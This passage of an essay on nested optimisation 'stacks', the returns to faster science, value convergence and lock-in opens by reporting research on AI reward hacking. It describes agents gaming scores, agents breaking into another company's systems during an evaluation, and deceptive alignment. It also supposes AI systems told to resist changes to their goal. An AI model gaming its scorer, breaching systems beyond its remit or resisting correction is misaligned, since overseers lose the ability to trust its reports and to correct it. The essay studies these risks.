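More training doesn't necessarily help either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models played simple games with a visible score and a hidden safety score. They often did well on the visible score but badly on safety. Further training didn't fix this, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one. In one game, a model that looked safe had just misunderstood the rules.

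These tests are all artificial, but METR reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### When a slow outer loop can correct the drift

The main reply is that the level above can detect when a proxy stops working and replace it. In the website model, someone who checks the site halfway through can tell the software to protect variety and well-being from then on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, at least in theory, changing the proxy at regular intervals can produce real gains where a fixed proxy leads to a loss. An outer loop that selects by real outcomes, such as bankruptcy, doesn't need anyone to notice the problem.

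Some experimental evidence supports this. Srikanth and colleagues, whose outer loop selected research agents by hidden scores, also tested agents from their eight-day run on a different kind of work, writing fast code for graphics chips. The first agent hacked the reward in 55% of cases, one from about halfway through the run in 39%, and the last in 32%, although nobody had selected for this decline. The last agent also repaired a faulty scoring script instead of exploiting it. But there were only 38 test cases, so the drop was from 21 cases to 12, and the company was testing its own system.

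If agents can adapt to a fixed test, the outer loop may have to change the test too. The system described in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) does this, but it promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against an outside standard. It also tests the new evaluator on research papers that an earlier one wrongly accepted. The outside standard is then the protected level, and any error in it can spread to everything below.

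Whether correction comes in time depends on how much the inner loop changes between checks. Suppose a website updates its rankings every month, and each update removes a thousandth of the remaining benefit to users. If lawmakers step in after five years, 94% of the benefit is left. If the site updates every day instead, only 16% is left, because the inner loop has run about 30 times as often before they act.

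Natural selection has likewise had little time to respond to contraception. It presumably favours people whose inherited traits lead them to have more children even when they can avoid it, but the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago. People may change their way of life many times before selection has much effect.

Faster checks don't help if they rely on the same proxy as the level below. They may also fail if the inner optimizer can tell when somebody is checking. In one version of this problem, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a trained system pursues the intended goal only as a means to some other goal, and may stop once training can no longer change it. A correction may also come too late to matter if it arrives after lock-in, when some feature of the future has become very hard to change.

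## Why the number of levels matters for the long-run future

Adding a level to a stack could make changes happen sooner, lead to a different outcome, or change who decides. A new level above the bakery might bring a town good bread five years earlier, change which bread it eats for centuries, or hand the choice of bread to an investor's software. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, we could learn that AI research can sustain its own acceleration and still know little about where it leads.

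### What arriving sooner is worth

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares ways of changing the future by drawing a curve. Its height is the value humanity produces in a year, and the area under it is the total value of the future. The method works with many theories of value, as long as the value of different years can be added together. Ord gives a distant year the same weight as this one.

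He calls a change that shifts the whole curve earlier an advancement. With a fixed end date, such as a collision with an asteroid, history skips a stretch at today's level and gains one of the same length at the final level:

value of an advancement = (final value per year − present value per year) × years gained

If humanity is going to destroy itself with its own technology, faster progress may also bring that end sooner. In that case, humanity loses some of the time it would have spent at today's level of development.

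An enhancement makes every year better by the same proportion, so its value grows with the length of the future. Suppose the value of a year climbs steadily from 1 today to 10 over the next thousand years, then stays at 10 until humanity ends. The table gives the value of each change, where one unit is the value of a year at today's level.

| Change | If humanity lasts a million years | If it lasts a billion |
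|---|---|---|
| Everything happens a year sooner, with the same end date | +9 | +9 |
| Everything happens a year sooner, including the end | −1 | −1 |
| Every year is 0.1% better | +10,000 | +10 million |

A new level in a stack may resemble what Ord calls a speed-up, which makes all later progress faster. In this example, a permanent speed-up of 0.1% is worth only 4.5, because it shortens the thousand-year climb by one year and there is no further progress to speed up after that. If the climb from 1 to 10 took the whole million years, the same speed-up would be worth about 4,500.

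Reducing near-term extinction risk works much like an enhancement, since it also multiplies the value of everything that follows. Ord estimates that, for a species with a million years ahead of it, a one-year advancement is roughly as good as raising the chance of near-term survival by one part in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival is much easier, because advancing everything by a year might take the equivalent of a year's effort from everyone alive.

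Speed still matters to people alive now. Nine years of the world's present welfare is an enormous benefit by ordinary standards, and someone with a fatal disease has good reason to want a cure sooner. Ord also treats all kinds of progress as moving together, though he admits they don't. A programme that speeds up defences more than weapons could reduce the risk of extinction, and that benefit would last.

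Many improvements that look permanent are advancements, because somebody else would have made them later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought it forward rather than making it possible. Most of what a faster research stack discovers might also have been discovered later without it. Ord suggests that a change is more likely to last if it saves something irreplaceable or improves people's values shortly before those values become fixed.

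### Is faster science good on balance?

The economist Matt Clancy ran a programme at the funder Open Philanthropy that tried to make science work better. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), he studied whether this was a good idea if faster science might also help someone engineer a pandemic.

He gives an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. If better methods make science 10% faster, it is about a year ahead after ten years. A cheap tool for engineering viruses then appears in year nine instead of year ten. If AI that could defend against such viruses still arrives in year ten, the world spends an extra year exposed.

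Clancy's model compares a normal year of science with a year in which science stops. Stopping for a year would eventually leave everyone about 0.25% poorer than they would have been, and life expectancy would lose about seven months of its usual yearly progress. But the "time of perils", his name for a period of greater danger from engineered viruses, would begin a year later. He discounts later benefits by 2% a year because the world might change so much that we can no longer use past trends to judge what science does, not because he thinks future people matter less.

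Leaving extinction aside, the benefits of science far outweigh the new dangers. The dangers would have to kill about 0.15% of the world's population every year to cancel the benefits. Clancy took his estimates of the danger from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The forecasts of superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, imply about 0.002% a year, and those of experts on the risks imply 0.04%.

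Extinction makes the answer much less clear, because it would also destroy the value of everything that could have come later. His test is roughly whether

benefit of a year of science > yearly risk of extinction × value of the future

In his preferred version of the model, the benefit is about 0.03 years of the world's present welfare, or 0.02 years with the experts' higher death rates. The table shows how valuable the future must be before faster science stops being worth the risk.

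| Whose forecast | Yearly risk of extinction | Break-even value of the future, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | About 19,000 |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 |

A 2% chance of a million more years like the present is worth 20,000 such years in expectation. On these figures, anyone who thinks the chance is at least that high should oppose faster science, whichever forecast is right.

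Clancy still favours faster science. He thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks themselves. If the experts are right, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, making it too late to slow down. If it isn't too late, he sees a 50% chance that faster science would also end the dangerous period sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its risks as separate goals.

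The losses in that 6% of cases could still outweigh the gains in all the others, as he acknowledges. By the formula above, they would if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. But his assumptions also give a 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science makes extinction less likely, which could cancel much of the loss. For anyone who expects a long future, the value of faster science depends almost entirely on whether it lengthens or shortens the dangerous period, which can't be determined from the model.

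Making science better as well as faster probably wouldn't be enough by itself. Clancy calculates that a programme putting science a year ahead would also have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to avoid adding to the total risk, but he estimates that a typical year of science reduces ordinary health risks by about 0.26%. Work aimed directly at defences might do better. His figures leave out the dangers of AI, so we can't use them to judge whether a faster loop of AI research would be good.

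### Technology may converge where values don't

If many different paths lead to the same technology, the lasting differences between futures must come from something else. Magnus Vinding's *What might we infer about optimized futures?* makes this case. It defines an optimized future as one in which important technologies, such as computing, materials and transport, are about as good as physics allows. Vinding thinks such a future is reasonably likely (perhaps more than 10%) because almost anyone with a goal has a reason to want better tools. People who just want faster computers and cheaper energy push technology in that direction without planning to.

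Civilizations that started out very differently might therefore end up with similar machines. They could still differ in what their machines do, how much of space they occupy and what they know. Vinding concludes that advancing technology may have little long-term benefit compared with improving values and institutions, which face weaker pressure towards any single result. He says computing could reach its limits within about 250 years at current rates of growth.

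His conclusion holds only if humanity survives long enough to reach the final technology. The order in which inventions arrive can matter a great deal, even when the final list is the same. If a civilization invents engineered viruses before it has defences against them, it may never reach the technology it was heading for.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether people would converge on good values too. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People can sometimes hit a narrow target by aiming at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The question is then whether people would aim at what is actually good.

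People with very different values already agree on a lot, such as the importance of health and wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these are useful for almost any goal. Vinding expects technology to converge for the same reason, but that reason stops applying once people have all the health and wealth they can use. Someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters might then want to turn people into beings in undisturbed bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences might find the result almost worthless. The further people pursue their different values, the more the outcomes may differ.

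Better reasoning might not bring them back together. If there are moral facts, they could be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions have no obvious reason to reach the same conclusions. Greater wealth might not make people much more generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

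MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people who disagree. If most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies we can reach. Both would get nearly everything they want. Trade works less well when each group wants to use every galaxy in its own way. It could also be ruined if one group threatens to create things another finds terrible in order to win concessions.

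MacAskill used to think that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments for trade helped raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. These numbers are personal judgements, and they depend heavily on the assumption that a good future is a narrow target. If a good future needs only a modest amount of resources, a small group that cares about it could probably buy it. But the essay gives good reason to doubt that better technology will bring better values. If both essays are right, a stack with more levels will mostly reach the same machines sooner, and how those machines are used will still depend on the objective at the top.

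### Who does the deciding

One speculative argument is that the power to set objectives will itself move away from individuals. It starts from the fact that once somebody has solved a problem and stored the solution, others can look it up with little effort instead of working it out again. If we imagine all the solved problems as a sphere, fresh search happens on the surface and reuse happens inside. When the radius grows tenfold, the surface grows 100-fold and the volume 1,000-fold. The amount of fresh search increases, but its share of all activity falls to about a tenth of what it was.

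People already depend heavily on stored solutions. A programmer with an awkward problem asks a language model, and a scientist starts a project by reading what others have found. As help becomes easier to get, each person or AI system can specialize more narrowly and rely on others for the rest. Humans evolved to survive with little outside help, so each of us can set goals, explore, learn and invent, but a specialized AI system might do only one of these.

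Something similar happened when single cells began to live together as animals. A liver cell can't survive alone, but the animal it belongs to can find food, escape danger and reproduce. On this view, general agency (the ability to choose goals and find new ways of reaching them) would survive but move from the parts to the larger wholes they form.

How large they would be depends on the cost of doing work internally and the cost of hiring outsiders. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm does a job itself when that is cheaper. Better communication makes it easier to hire outsiders, but it also makes a large organization easier to run, and many firms have grown larger instead of splitting into networks of contractors. If AI minds could share knowledge directly or merge, a group of them might act as one. The speed of light would still limit the group's size, because a signal would take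 about 80 minutes to cross a group ten times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The argument assumes that no single system takes over first, that AI minds can exchange parts of themselves, and that they keep some individuality afterwards, none of which is certain. The sphere is also only an illustration. Stored solutions need upkeep, and many websites from the 1990s no longer work for lack of it. Stored solutions also fail when an opponent adapts to them, so a bank has to keep updating its defences against fraud. In competitive fields, fresh search may keep a much larger share than the sphere suggests.

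The weakest step is from dependence to agency. Most cells in an animal share almost all their genes and can pass them on only if the animal reproduces, so they have a common interest. Companies that rely on one another's products have no such common interest. James Buchanan denied that a market as a whole has any objective, and a more tightly connected economy wouldn't necessarily acquire one. Individuals could lose the power to decide without anyone else gaining it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the ways a good future could fail. Even if nearly everyone had the same values, competition might shape the future rather than anyone's choices.

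### Values that change without correction

Robin Hanson has recently raised a related worry, which he calls cultural drift. A culture's shared values work somewhat like the top level of a stack, because they influence what families, companies and governments try to achieve. Hanson argues that these values used to stay workable because there were many small cultures, and those with harmful values tended to shrink, collapse or copy their neighbours.

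He thinks this correction has become weaker. Trade, travel and mass media have merged thousands of local cultures into a few very large ones, and war, famine and disease now destroy fewer of them. Values also change faster than they used to. If most changes are for the worse and little removes the bad ones, values will tend to get worse. His main evidence is that birth rates in many countries have fallen below the level needed to keep the population steady.

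He contrasts this with companies, which are numerous and often fail, so competition can still shape how they work. The result would be a powerful stack whose top level is poorly corrected, with firms and laboratories getting better every year at serving values that nobody has tested.

Hanson judges a culture by whether it lasts and spreads, a standard many people would reject. A culture can spread through conquest or by denying women a choice about how many children to have. Falling birth rates may partly reflect people getting what they want. Stronger selection would also mean letting whole societies fail, and it would favour values that spread well over values that are good. Selection among cultures may also never have worked as reliably as he supposes. The Indian weaving trial found that badly managed firms can survive for years among many competitors.

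But his worry doesn't depend entirely on his standard. Whatever makes values good, a society needs some way to notice when its values are getting worse. Collapse used to provide one, and argument, experiment and the freedom to leave might partly replace it.

### When the top level stops changing

The opposite danger is lock-in, where the objective at the top can no longer change. Lock-in matters so much in Ord's framework because it could turn a small difference in values into a permanent enhancement or a permanent loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an early lock-in could also prevent later generations from creating an excellent future, even if they all wanted one.

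Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, but rulers die, their successors disagree, and people reinterpret old laws. Software could remove some of these obstacles. Suppose each copy of a digital record has a 1% chance of developing an error at any one position between checks. With nine independent copies and a majority vote at each position, the chance of an error getting through falls to about one in 80 million. An AI system could preserve a statement of its objective far more exactly than any dynasty or church has.

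Even if its wording never changed, an objective would become permanent only if the levels below kept carrying it out and nobody outside was strong enough to overturn it. The risk of this happening would therefore be greatest if one group controlled the most capable AI systems, faced no serious rival, and told those systems to resist any change to their goal. But goals can change as they pass through a series of proxies, so what became permanent might still be a distorted version of what the group had wanted.

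Some useful tools could make this easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very capable AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help groups with different values trust each other's promises. These contracts might also bind people who are not yet born.

Leaving the top level open to change helps only if the changes are good enough. Suppose a society has a 30% chance of choosing a good objective today. If it locks that objective in, the chance stays at 30%. Suppose instead that it reviews the objective once a century, and that each review has a 10% chance of replacing a bad objective with a good one and a 1% chance of doing the reverse. The chance of having a good objective rises to about 72% after ten reviews, and in the long run approaches

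10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

If each review instead had a 30% chance of spoiling a good objective, the long-run figure would be 25%, slightly worse than locking in the first choice. Hanson's worry is in effect that we may be closer to this case. That would be a reason to improve the reviews before deciding whether to end them, since lock-in also removes any chance of discovering a mistake.

Spreading power among several groups would help keep an objective open to change, because someone could object. It would also raise the chance that at least one group with some power has good values. But a majority can still ban something that a minority values highly, so voting alone may not protect the best futures. Large decisions, such as who may settle other star systems, could expire after a set time unless people renew them.

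MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many people might now be content with a comfortable life and would give up distant resources for little in return, but might want those resources for themselves once they were very rich. An early agreement could therefore be easier to reach than a late one, which conflicts with the case for waiting until people know more. One compromise would be to agree early on shares and on rules for revising them, and leave open what each group does with its share. The protected level would then be a procedure. People could still get the procedure wrong, but it would commit them to less than a fixed goal would.

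### How much leverage the higher levels offer

Work on the upper levels attracts people who care about the long-run future because its effects could be so large relative to the effort. A simple calculation in Clancy's interview starts with the $360 billion or so that the world spends on science each year. If $1 billion a year could make that spending 10% more effective, the gain would equal an extra $36 billion of research, 36 times what the $1 billion would fund directly. He values each dollar of science spending at about $70 in benefits to society, so the gain would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year.

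Clancy made up the 10% as an illustration. To beat ordinary research, the $1 billion has to make science only about 0.28% more effective, but funders usually can't measure an improvement that small, and few ways of reforming science have good evidence behind them.

Vance thinks most people put too little effort into the higher levels. She describes lawyers who spend thirty years practising law, three years getting the degree, and three minutes deciding what to do after college. She also warns against doing only meta-level work, a mistake she thinks is common among people who enjoy abstract ideas. Someone who does this achieves less than a ten-year-old who mows a neighbour's lawn for a dollar.

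Vance gives the example of mathematics that helps science, which helps engineering, which makes people more productive. If the science is irrelevant to the engineering, the mathematics adds nothing to productivity. If each of the three links has a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain works one time in eight, so the mathematics would have to be worth eight times as much when it succeeds to match working directly on productivity. She counts the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a success with just two levels above the practical result, and it needed dozens of world-class scientists and hundreds of excellent engineers.

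The Manhattan Project also shows that leverage can multiply harm. A better way of choosing experiments will help whoever uses it, including someone designing a weapon. Anyone working on the upper levels therefore needs to know how people at the lower levels are likely to use that work, which gets harder as the number of levels grows.

Vance advises people to keep doing practical things, especially unfamiliar ones. A first trip to a grocery store provides food and also teaches the shopper how grocery stores work. Similarly, someone who wants to improve how institutions choose their goals could start by helping one hospital or city council with one real decision. That would do some good even if the general method never spread, and it would quickly reveal problems that are easy to miss when working several levels up.
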